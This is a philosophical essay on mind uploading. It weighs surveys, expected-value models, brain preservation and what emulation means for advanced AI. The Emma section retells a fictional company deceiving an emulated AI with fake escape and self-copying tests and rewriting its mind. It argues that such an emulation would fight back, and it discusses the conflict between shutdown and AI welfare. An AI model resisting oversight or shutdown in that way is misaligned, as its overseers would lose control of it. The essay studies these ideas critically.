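Of the 7,685 professional philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 of them answered the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*). About 54 percent accepted or leaned towards "death", 28 percent towards "survival", and the rest gave some other answer. Many had volunteered to answer extra questions, but those who had to answer this one gave similar replies.

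A philosopher could choose "death" because they think the upload would feel nothing, or because they think it would be conscious but a different person. The survey's question about teletransportation helps to separate these reasons, because the duplicate would have an ordinary living brain and hardly anyone doubts that it would be conscious. On that question, 40 percent of philosophers leaned towards death and 35 percent towards survival. Doubts about identity alone could therefore explain most of the "death" answers about uploading, leaving perhaps 14 percentage points for doubts that a computer could be conscious. This inference is rough because more people answered the teletransportation question.

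In 2009, more philosophers leaned towards survival than towards death in the teletransporter case, the reverse of the later result. This change doesn't show that philosophers have become more pessimistic, because the earlier survey covered 99 selected departments, while the later one covered far more and calculated its percentages differently.

Some of the 2020 questions are about the mind but not identity. When asked which kinds of thing have some conscious members, 39 percent of respondents included future AI systems, 27 percent ruled them out, and the rest did neither. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, with 33 percent support. On Searle's Chinese Room, 67 percent said that the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18 percent said that it does. Agar had suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would reveal some hostility to Searle's argument. Most of these respondents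 agree with Searle about the room, though they came from every branch of philosophy. Many of them evidently don't conclude that no computer could be conscious, since far fewer respondents ruled out conscious AI.

Philosophers who expected to survive uploading were also more likely to expect conscious AI, but SelfAwarePatterns' blog post on the results, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), notes that such correlations were weak. We would expect weak correlations if many philosophers were thinking mainly about identity when they answered the uploading question.

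People who specialise in digital minds are much more confident that a computer could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 people in early 2025 how likely it is that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. The median answer was 90 percent and the most common was 100 percent. The median estimate of the chance that anyone would ever create one was 73 percent. Respondents rated brain simulations as the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, which is encouraging for uploads.

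Caviola and Saad recruited their survey respondents largely through digital minds research groups, AI organisations and professional contacts, and they warn that people who take digital minds seriously are probably overrepresented. Estimates also varied by profession. The median chance given for digital minds existing by 2040 was 50.5 percent among digital minds researchers, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among professional forecasters, though only seven forecasters took part.

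McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work on preserving human bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. They asked whether an emulation of the respondents themselves, done as well as possible and perhaps on brainlike hardware, would be real revival with continuity of experience. At least 73 percent leaned towards yes, and 23 percent leaned towards no. To agree, a respondent had to think both that the emulation would be conscious and that it would be the same person. These practitioners were far more optimistic than the philosophers, but only 22 of the 46 people invited replied, and many of those 22 have built careers on the hope of revival.

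Most surveys of the general public haven't measured whether people expect uploads to be conscious. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, gave 1,007 online participants a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions onto a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants rated the morality of his decision from 1 to 7. The average was 4.6 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.2 among those who were unsure, and 3.9 among believers. Because the story says the scientist wakes up, the ratings don't show whether participants would have expected that, but they do suggest that many people would have moral reservations about uploading even if it worked.

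### From opinions to a probability

The chance of surviving uploading isn't necessarily 28 percent just because 28 percent of philosophers expect to survive it. Someone who leans towards survival might be 55 or 99 percent sure. Suppose that those who lean towards survival give it an 80 percent chance on average, those who lean towards death give it 20 percent, and the rest give it 50 percent. The average estimate is about 42 percent. If the first two groups are much more confident, at 95 and 5 percent, the average is about 38 percent.

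Someone with no view of her own might therefore start at around 40 percent. This happens to match the earlier estimate for scanning and destroying the brain, which was an 80 percent chance of consciousness times a 50 percent chance of identity.

For consciousness alone, the range is wider. The same method gives about 54 percent for the philosophers' answers on future AI, while the digital minds specialists' median was 90 percent for possibility in principle. Neither figure is specific to uploads. An upload on a computer can't be conscious if no computer can be, and even if some computers can, a particular upload might lack whatever makes them conscious.

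Agar's principle of epistemic modesty is a reason to give these opinions some weight, but they don't deserve much. Philosophers read many of the same arguments, so 1,000 answers are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent judgments. Nobody has a track record on this question either. We trust weather forecasters partly because we can check how often it rained when they predicted rain, but nobody has ever been able to check a prediction about whether an upload was conscious.

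The surveys are therefore most useful as a warning against extreme confidence. Someone who is 99 percent sure that she would survive a scan, or that she wouldn't, should be able to explain what so many informed people have missed. But she can't use the surveys to choose between a 60 and an 80 percent chance of survival. At 60 percent, a successful scan has to be worth at least 1.67 times as much as staying biological to justify the risk, compared with 1.25 times at 80 percent.

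People also disagree about how good a successful upload would be. In the PhilPapers survey, 45 percent of philosophers leaned towards choosing immortality and 41 percent leaned against it. Someone who doesn't want to live forever may have little reason to gamble on an upload, whatever the odds.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Schneider's advice to wait is sound only if waiting doesn't sacrifice too much. Suppose a woman gives uploading an 80 percent chance of success. Staying biological is worth 1 to her, success is worth 1.5, and failure is worth 0. The expected value of uploading now is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

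Alternatively, she could wait for a test that will tell her for certain whether uploading would work. There is an 80 percent chance that the result will be good, in which case she uploads. Otherwise she stays biological, which is worth 1. Let *d* be the share of a successful upload's value that she loses through the delay. Then:

value of waiting = 0.8 × 1.5(1 − *d*) + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2(1 − *d*) + 0.2

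Waiting is better than uploading now if 1.2*d* is less than 0.2, which means *d* must be below one sixth. At exactly one sixth, the delay reduces the value of success from 1.5 to 1.25, halving the gain she hoped for over staying biological.

The test is worth 0.2 because it would save her life in the one case in five in which uploading would kill her. The more confident she is that she would survive uploading, or the more she wants to be an upload, the less delay she should accept.

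| Chance of success | Value of success | Uploading now | Waiting, if delay costs nothing | Waiting is better if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 17% |
| 80% | 5 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 5% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 3.5% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the test is free, never wrong and certain to arrive, and that it settles both whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be her. They also depend on the woman staying alive while she waits and wanting only the highest expected value. If she dislikes risk, she should be willing to wait longer.

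The assumption about the test is the least realistic. Suppose she will upload at a set deadline unless a test has detected a failure by then. Let *c* be the chance that a test both arrives in time and would detect a failure. Waiting is then better only if *d* is less than *c*/6. If Schneider's chip test were certain to arrive in time but had only a 25 percent chance of revealing a loss of experience, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile if *d* were more than about 4 percent. If she thinks no test could detect the loss, waiting for one has no value.

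She could also wait for a test without a deadline and never upload if none appears. Even if the delay has no downside and the test would be perfect, this is better than uploading now only if the test is more likely than not to appear.

The biggest drawback of waiting is the risk of dying first. If there is no other drawback, the woman should accept up to a one in seven chance of dying before a perfect test arrives. This leaves aside the value of the years she lives in the meantime. A healthy thirty-year-old could wait ten years with a much lower risk than that, but an eighty-year-old couldn't.

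### When there is no time to wait

A person with a month to live can't wait for a test and has little to lose. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for her. Suppose her last month is worth 0.01 on the scale used above and a successful upload is still worth 1.5. Uploading is then the better bet if it has more than a 0.7 percent chance of success.

Even people who strongly doubt that computers can be conscious could accept those odds. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that chips can support experience, and a 50 percent chance that a conscious upload would be her. Her chance of surviving is only 2.5 percent, but uploading is still worth 0.0375, almost four times as much as her last month.

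An unconscious copy would leave her no worse off than dying would, so that risk barely matters to her decision. But a conscious upload with a terrible life could leave her worse off. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not care about your interests, and add that this might be more worrying for people who believe the emulation would be them.

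Suppose a good life as an upload is worth 1.5 to a dying person and a terrible one is worth −10. If one conscious upload in ten has a terrible life, the average value is 0.35, and uploading may be worth trying. If one in five does, the average is −0.8, and she should refuse. The chance that she survives as an upload affects the size of the expected gain or loss, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. She should therefore worry more about who would control the computer than about whether the upload would be conscious.

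### Instructions for a preserved brain

Nobody dying today can upload, but some people arrange to have their brain preserved in the hope of revival. Several hundred people have already been preserved, and thousands more have signed up. Technicians either cool the brain to a very low temperature, with chemicals that limit ice formation, or use aldehydes to lock its proteins in place. They can also do both.

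Any form of revival depends on whether the preserved brain still holds the information behind the person's memory and character. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American doctors to imagine an ideal case in which technicians preserve a patient within minutes of cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies show that the brain's structure is intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate of the chance that such a brain still held a significant amount of the information needed for long-term memory and personality was 25.5 percent.

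The same three researchers had earlier asked neuroscientists a similar question, and the median answer was 40 percent. *How likely is brain preservation to work*, a post by one of the three, reports 312 respondents. Two of the researchers work for organisations that promote or study preservation, but the doctors' low estimate suggests the survey wasn't simply a way of collecting favourable answers.

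These percentages are not estimates of how likely an emulation is to be conscious, because a doctor could be certain that the brain retained everything and still think a computer model of it would feel nothing. A few doctors raised consciousness or identity in their comments, and one wrote, "We don't understand how consciousness works."

To estimate the chance of surviving as an emulation, a person has to combine the two kinds of doubt. If she gives a scanned and emulated brain a 40 percent chance of being both conscious and her, multiplying that by the doctors' median estimate gives about 10 percent, and multiplying it by the neuroscientists' gives 16 percent. Both figures are too high for a real case, because they leave out the chance that nobody ever builds the technology and the chance that the organisation storing her brain goes bankrupt.

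Most preservations also take place in worse conditions. Technicians can't legally start until a doctor has declared the patient dead, and the brain deteriorates quickly after the heart stops. About 71 percent of the doctors would allow a dying patient to take an anti-clotting drug beforehand to improve preservation. If the patient has chosen assisted dying and is already unconscious, 44 percent supported letting technicians start before the heart stops, and 29 percent opposed it.

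A person who arranges preservation should also say how she wants to be revived. McKenzie and colleagues asked the practitioners how likely each of three methods was ever to be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. None of the methods exists yet. The table gives the average answers and the main risks.

| Method | Practitioners' estimate | What the person would have afterwards | Main philosophical risk |
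|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the cells in place | 23% | Her own brain | Small, if the repairs are minor |
| Taking the brain apart and rebuilding it molecule by molecule | 53% | A living brain, made of new or original molecules | Identity |
| Scanning the brain and emulating it | 62% | A computer | Consciousness and identity |

Emulation loses its apparent advantage once she allows for her own doubts. Suppose she gives uploads an 80 percent chance of being conscious, and thinks emulation and rebuilding each have a 50 percent chance of preserving her identity. Her chances of surviving are then similar, at about 25 percent by emulation, 27 percent by rebuilding and 23 percent by repair. If she gives uploads only a 20 percent chance of being conscious, emulation falls to 6 percent and the others stay the same. The practitioners' estimates are probably optimistic, and some practitioners may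 already have allowed for their doubts about identity, but the comparison shows how much her view of consciousness affects the choice.

It matters because 14 of the 22 practitioners expected emulation to be available first. The best-known proposal for emulation is to slice the brain and scan the slices, after which nobody could repair it. If she leaves no instructions, whoever is looking after her brain might use the first method that works, even if that is emulation, the only method that risks producing an unconscious copy.

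She could ask them to wait for a method that gives her a living brain, and to emulate her only if they are about to lose her brain or if a date she has set arrives. Waiting harms a preserved person much less than a living one, because she doesn't age or notice the time passing, although everyone she knows may be gone when she wakes. The main danger is that her brain could be damaged or lost in storage.

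Suppose she thinks emulation has a 40 percent chance of letting her survive. She also thinks biological revival has a 30 percent chance of becoming available before her deadline, and that it would give her a 90 percent chance of surviving. If it doesn't become available, her custodians will emulate her. If her brain lasts through the wait, her chance of surviving is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55 percent. Waiting is therefore better than immediate emulation if her brain has more than about a 73 percent chance of lasting that long.

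She could also forbid emulation altogether. This makes sense if she fears a bad life as an upload, or can't bear the thought of an unconscious copy using her name. It makes less sense if she only doubts that emulation would work, since she has no chance of coming back if her brain decays in storage.

Organisations can't safely guess what their clients want. Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43 percent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after destructive uploading, as about the person they are today. The post describes this answer as baffling. Someone in that 43 percent should probably ask for emulation as soon as it is safe, but anyone who finds the answer baffling needs to write different instructions.

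### Keeping the original

If a healthy person uploaded without destroying her brain, she could avoid risking her life, but she might not gain much because her body would keep ageing. If the upload had no experience, it could still serve her as a very capable assistant. If it was conscious but a different person, that person would get the long life she had wanted.

Some benefits don't depend on whether the upload is conscious or the same person. It could finish her book, run her company or help raise her children after her death. She might have good reasons to want this, but they are more like reasons for making a will than for taking a treatment that could save her life.

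If scanners ever become precise enough, a better plan would be to store the scan and run it only when she dies. She would keep her whole biological life, worth 1, and then take the same gamble as a dying person. If she gives the upload a 40 percent chance of being conscious and being her, and values the extra life at 1, the plan is worth 1.4. Destroying her healthy brain now would be worth only 0.6, even if she had the same chance of surviving and valued success at 1.5. She would have to update the scan regularly, because an upload made from an old scan would be missing the years since.

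Running the upload while she was still alive would complicate this plan. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation think each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, whose death would be as real as anyone else's. Others think identity lies mainly in memories, so it might be acceptable to create and delete copies as long as the memories survive. On the first view, an upload that had been running for ten years would be no substitute for the original when she died.

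Agar opposes keeping the original too, for a different reason. He thinks biological people and uploads probably couldn't live together on stable terms. The bioethicist James Hughes believes that a democracy could treat them as equals despite huge differences in ability. Agar replies that this might work if the differences were moderate and roughly constant, but probably not if the uploads kept gaining power at an accelerating rate while biological people stayed much the same. This is a serious objection to a world full of rapidly improving uploads, but a weak one to one woman storing a scan, particularly if she leaves instructions that nobody should upgrade the upload.

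## What the risk means for emulation and advanced AI

Companies and governments might want brain emulations even if nobody wanted to live forever. A million copies of a good engineer could do a great deal of engineering, so emulation is a possible route to advanced AI. Uploading is also one of the few proposals for how people might keep up with far more intelligent machines. An emulation without experience could still be an excellent engineer. But if uploads have no experience, someone who uploaded to avoid being left behind would lose everything, and so would a society that uploaded.

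### Copying a brain to build an AI

Chalmers argues that brain emulation would produce AI of at least human level. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulation that behaved roughly like a human brain would then be as intelligent as a human. Searle would deny that the emulation was really thinking. Chalmers avoids that dispute by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because machines that did superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

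Emulation doesn't depend on machine learning, the method behind today's AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, points out that the two have different bottlenecks, so a slowdown in one wouldn't necessarily slow the other. It cites a 2008 roadmap in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about a 50 percent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064.

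The main attraction of emulation is that an emulated mind might have human values. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people expect alignment (making AI systems pursue goals that people would endorse) to be easier if the AI's architecture mirrors our own. Chalmers thinks an emulation would probably share the basic values of the person it came from. Those values would be imperfect, but at least we understand their imperfections. His maxims for handling superintelligence begin with "Human-based AI first (if possible)."

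This hope doesn't require the emulation to be conscious. If it is a functional isomorph of a kind and honest woman, it will keep promises and help strangers as she would, even if it feels nothing.

An uploaded person's values might change in her new circumstances, though. Chalmers notes that the ordinary wish to survive could lead emulations to care more about one another than about biological people, and that designers might alter emulations' values or run many copies of one person. Nobody has seen how a decent person behaves when she has been copied a million times and thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else.

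Timing is a bigger problem. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons writes that he took up brain emulation mainly to limit the harm that advanced AI might do, by passing human thought and behaviour directly to AI models. He is now "less certain" that this would work, given how fast AI is developing. If other kinds of AI reach human level while a human emulation is still decades away, emulation will come too late to give the first human-level systems their values. Chalmers saw this possibility in 2010 and thought it was probably unrealistic to hold back all other AI research until emulation was ready.

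### Uploading to keep up with machines

Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans once superintelligent machines exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation would mean living apart from the machines and ignoring what they achieve. Inferiority would mean living among them as lesser beings, which he thinks might be unworkable because they would function far faster than we do. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. To match the machines in the long run, he says, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely."

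If uploads have no experience, integrating humanity with advanced AI through uploading would amount to human extinction. The people would be gone, and AI systems would be working alongside unconscious programs with their names and memories.

Chalmers allows that being inferior to the machines might be more attractive if they cared about our happiness above everything else, though he would still much rather be their peer. That preference makes sense only for someone fairly confident of surviving the change. A person who stays inferior can still enjoy her children and her garden, but she would lose all enjoyment if becoming the machines' equal ended her consciousness.

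Agar draws the opposite lesson for AI research today. If uploading will be a bad bet, he writes, we should encourage researchers to avoid "more dangerous paths" and to proceed with caution. He doesn't say which paths he means. One sensible reading is that nobody should plan for a world in which people have to upload to keep up. His wager doesn't show that every healthy person should refuse to upload, but this advice still holds because a society also has to work for the people who refuse.

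It also wouldn't help if Searle were right that computers can't think. Machines that acted superintelligent without thinking, which Agar calls "quasi-super-intelligent", would be just as powerful as machines that really thought.

### When everyone takes the same gamble

If an upload is conscious but is a different person, the original person is dead, but someone still exists who can enjoy things and grieve for her. A civilisation that made this mistake would have killed its citizens and replaced them with other people, which is terrible but not the end of conscious life. Chalmers distinguishes how good a future is for a person and those they care about from how good it is that such a world exists at all. The risk that an upload is someone else mainly affects the first, while the risk that it is unconscious affects both.

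People who upload also share the consciousness risk. If 1,000 people have unrelated operations that each carry a 20 percent risk of death, about 800 will survive, and there is practically no chance that all will die. But if the 20 percent is the chance that no digital computer can be conscious, then either all 1,000 uploads have experiences or none do. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, and the average number of survivors is still 800, but with uploading, society has a 20 percent chance of losing all 1,000 people.

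This matters because survivors can have children and start again. Suppose a future in which everyone stays biological is worth 1, one in which everyone uploads successfully is worth 1.5, and there is an 80 percent chance that uploads are conscious. This example leaves aside the identity risk.

| What people do | If uploads are conscious | If they aren't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays biological | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
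| Everyone uploads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 90% upload, and the rest could rebuild most of what was lost | 1.45 | 0.8 | 1.32 |
| 90% upload, and the rest could never recover | 1.45 | 0.1 | 1.18 |

Keeping a tenth of the population biological sacrifices little if uploads are conscious and could save a great deal if they aren't. With these numbers, it is worth doing if the remaining people could restore the world to more than a fifth of its former value. But they wouldn't know they needed to, because the uploads would seem fine. The biological people would need secure land, resources and legal rights from the start, in case they were the only people left. If Agar is right that biological people and uploads couldn't live together on stable terms, this arrangement would be hard to maintain.

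Competition could also push people into uploading before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose people give themselves a 50 percent chance of surviving the upload and value success at 1.5 and failure at 0, so that uploading is worth 0.75 to them. Staying biological is worth 1 while most others do the same, so they refuse. But if enough others upload and take the good jobs because they can work without sleep, the value of staying biological falls to 0.6. Uploading is then the better option, although nobody has learned anything new about consciousness. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 0.75 when they could have had 1.

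In this example, nobody has a reason to upload until many others have, so an early limit on the number of uploads might be enough to prevent the rush. Without a limit, a few enthusiasts could start it. As Agar says, people might upload even though it is irrational.

Governments may be reluctant to set limits. Chalmers warns that financial, intellectual and military competition could lead developers to ignore safety constraints on AI. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might try to prevent superhuman AI, they generally agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. A government could reason the same way about a rival with a million uploaded engineers.

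Public doubt wouldn't do much to slow uploading either. Partial uploads would probably convince most people that uploads are conscious, as Chalmers expects, and would do so just as quickly if he were wrong about consciousness. Uploads would also join the debate, and if they could vote in a referendum on their own consciousness, they would vote the same way whether or not they were conscious.

### A rich world with nobody in it

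Even if uploads start out conscious, their descendants might not be. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploads that make many copies of themselves and compete for work. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module that works better than its own, a language module to express its thoughts, and an executive module to manage its life. More efficient rivals gradually drive out uploads that insist on doing everything themselves.

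Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only modules and vast networks of modules trading with one another. Bostrom describes a rich, technologically advanced society that contains structures far more intelligent than anything today but no being whose welfare matters.

He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or processors, so on his view the uploads could be conscious at first and lose their consciousness through competition, not because they run on silicon. Functionalism doesn't rule this out, because Chalmers's principle covers only systems that keep the brain's organisation, and the uploads in this story gradually give theirs up.

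Competition could be fierce because uploads can reproduce by copying. Bostrom suggests that their population could double in days or less, far faster than any economy grows. Average income would fall until uploads could barely afford to run. A government that guaranteed every upload an income but allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

Bostrom isn't predicting any of this, and he points out that it might not happen. The most efficient mind might be a bundle of abilities much like a human one, if the language module has to fit the arithmetic module and both have to fit the executive. Conscious beings might also keep some advantage from activities that look useless, as a peacock does from the tail that shows peahens he is fit, though Bostrom is sceptical about that. He also describes a future in which everyone remains conscious but does only repetitive, high-intensity work.

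*ems evolve* (2017), a blog post, explains why its author doesn't fear "the p-zombie apocalypse" and complains that people sometimes seem to use this worry as an excuse to oppose a future of emulations. The complaint has some force, because AI systems that weren't copied from humans could drive out conscious beings in the same way. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 18*, compares people who recoil from a future of emulations to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. The comparison is a fair warning against condemning emulations for living strangely, but it doesn't apply to emulations without experience, because there would be no one to reject.

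Bostrom thinks that if competition does lead this way, only a "singleton" could prevent disaster. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which needn't be a world government. It could, for example, limit copying or make sure that whole conscious minds prospered even when they were less efficient. This would deal with competition but could make the shared risk worse. A singleton that wrongly concluded that uploads were conscious could encourage everyone to upload, whereas in a divided world the people of some countries might stay biological. If a singleton is the answer, it should protect variety as well as restrain competition.

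### Emma, the emulation as a tool

A society that worried only about unconscious copies might treat conscious emulations terribly. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate this danger with the story of Emma, whom the fictional company OpenMind creates around 2080. In the story, governments have banned more advanced models of the old kind after AI disasters in the 2030s, and emulation looks like the best route to more capable AI.

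OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an upload of any one person. At first her mind is too disordered to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she is in a state like dreaming or psychosis. She begins to think coherently after about another million years of trial and error.

Then OpenMind tests whether she is safe. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped into the real world and gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she makes an unwelcome choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It makes her anxious or afraid whenever she has a forbidden thought, until the thoughts stop. For office work, the company finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. This stage takes a little under two years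 of ordinary time, in which about 10 million years pass for her. Tests on large groups of her copies add about 10 billion more years. OpenMind then puts her on sale, with special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

In the story, the science of consciousness strongly suggests that Emma has experiences. Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind probably wrongs her in at least ten ways. It creates her to be used, destroys her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. OpenMind may also harm her in ways we can't imagine, because her mind differs from ours.

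Bradley and Saad consider several defences. OpenMind could give Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering, but buying someone presents doesn't make it acceptable to punch her, and pleasure for a later Emma does nothing for the ones OpenMind has deleted. The company could say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because companies create the race by reasoning that way. OpenMind could also shape Emma to consent to everything. But she would consent only after the treatment her consent was supposed to justify, and she could hardly give informed consent while the company was deceiving her about where she was.

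The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, and unreasonable on current evidence to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 percent. At 1 percent, 10 billion years of testing amounts to an expected 100 million years of a person's life under those conditions. Someone convinced that only living things feel might put the chance much lower. And multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number is a risky way to make decisions, as Pascal's Wager shows. But the conclusion is only that OpenMind must justify what it does to Emma, and a 1 percent chance seems enough to require that, since we wouldn't let an airline take that kind of risk with its passengers.

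Emma's story also counts against using emulations as trustworthy AI. Emulations were expected to have decent human values already, but a company loses most of that advantage if it has to deceive and rewrite Emma before it is willing to sell her. A normal person who discovered she was living Emma's life would have good reason to fight back, and an unconscious emulation with the same organisation would fight just as hard. So treating emulations decently may make them safer even if they feel nothing.

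### Guarding against both mistakes

Policies that prevent one of these mistakes can encourage the other. If uploads have full political rights and can copy themselves freely, they may replace biological people, which would be a disaster if the uploads were unconscious. If uploads have no protection at all, they may end up like Emma.

| Policy | If emulations have no experience | If they have experience |
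|---|---|---|
| Stop making human emulations | Prevents people from being replaced by unconscious copies | Prevents mistreatment, but people who could have lived on as uploads die |
| Ban destructive uploading of healthy people | Saves the lives of those who would have uploaded | Denies people longer lives and does nothing for an emulation like Emma |
| Ban cruelty, deletion and forced work | Raises costs and makes dangerous systems harder to control | Prevents serious wrongs |
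| Allow uploads to vote and copy themselves without limit | Lets unconscious copies outvote and crowd out people | Respects them as citizens, but could impoverish everyone |
| Keep a secure biological population | Preserves conscious life | Costs relatively little |

A society could protect emulations from cruelty in case they are conscious, and refuse to let them replace everyone in case they aren't. These precautions are consistent because they guard against different losses, and neither requires deciding whether emulations are conscious. Some precautions are also cheap. Chalmers writes that switching off a simulation full of conscious AI systems "would be a form of genocide", but that we could slow it down while working on something else. Storing an emulation instead of deleting it would likewise make it possible to correct a mistake later, though somebody would have to keep paying for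 the storage.

Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on AI and emulation systems more advanced than today's leading ones until there is an adequate plan for safety and ethical treatment. They admit that the chance may be brief and the idea unrealistic. A moratorium is the only policy in the table that prevents both mistakes for as long as it lasts. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* leaned slightly towards thinking that a pause on creating conscious computers until 2040 would be good. Those in favour wanted time to prepare, while some critics feared that the first conscious computers would then arrive when more was at stake.

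Bradley and Saad also propose narrower measures, including bans on particular designs, legal protections and more research. They also suggest a tax that rises with the number of signs of consciousness a system shows and with how badly its owner would be treating it if it were conscious. Nobody would have to settle whether Emma feels anything to apply this tax. It would make treating her as OpenMind does expensive, and might persuade companies to build simpler tools when they don't need a whole person. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* similarly recommends planning which kinds of digital minds to create, as well as reforming moral norms and institutions.

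Making AI safe and treating it well will sometimes conflict. Developers may need to watch a powerful system closely and be able to shut it down, and either could wrong the system if it is conscious. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed about whether work on AI safety and work to protect digital minds would mostly help or hinder each other. The easiest way to avoid the conflict is not to build systems that are both dangerous and possibly conscious, as a powerful human emulation would be.

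### Should advanced AI come first?

Most of those respondents expected machines with general human-level intelligence to arrive before any conscious computer, so people may not get to choose which comes first. But having advanced AI before anyone can upload would have some advantages. Agar pointed out that superintelligent uploads would come too late to advise the first people deciding whether to upload. Superintelligence from machine learning might arrive in time to help them.

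It is less clear that the advice would settle anything. An AI might discover which details of the brain matter to behaviour, or find a flaw in the fading qualia argument that everyone has missed. Schons hopes that brain models will help to explain how the firing of neurons relates to consciousness, and AI could speed up that work. But if an upload would behave the same whether or not it was conscious, even a very intelligent AI could not tell which it was from its behaviour. The most an AI could do is find a better argument. People would have to be able to check that argument, and they should be especially careful if the AI came from a company that sold uploading.

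AI may also make uploading possible before it helps settle whether an uploaded mind would be conscious. Bradley and Saad note that AI already automates parts of mapping and modelling the brain, and that rapid growth in research done by AI could bring emulation much sooner than present progress suggests.

If superintelligent AI came first, the argument for uploading to keep up with it would be weaker. If the machines cared about people, they could help people live long biological lives, and there would be no hurry to upload. If they didn't, uploading would be a poor defence, because new uploads would start at a human level when the machines were already far ahead. Chalmers thinks humans couldn't expect to survive in the long run if a powerful AI were merely indifferent to their existence.

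People would feel the most pressure to upload if the machines did what their owners wanted and left everyone else unable to earn a living. A society could relieve that pressure with guaranteed incomes and secure rights, even without knowing whether uploads are conscious. In the earlier example, people with a 50 percent chance of surviving uploaded because the value of life in a biological body had fallen to 0.6. If these protections kept that value above 0.75, they would have no reason to upload.
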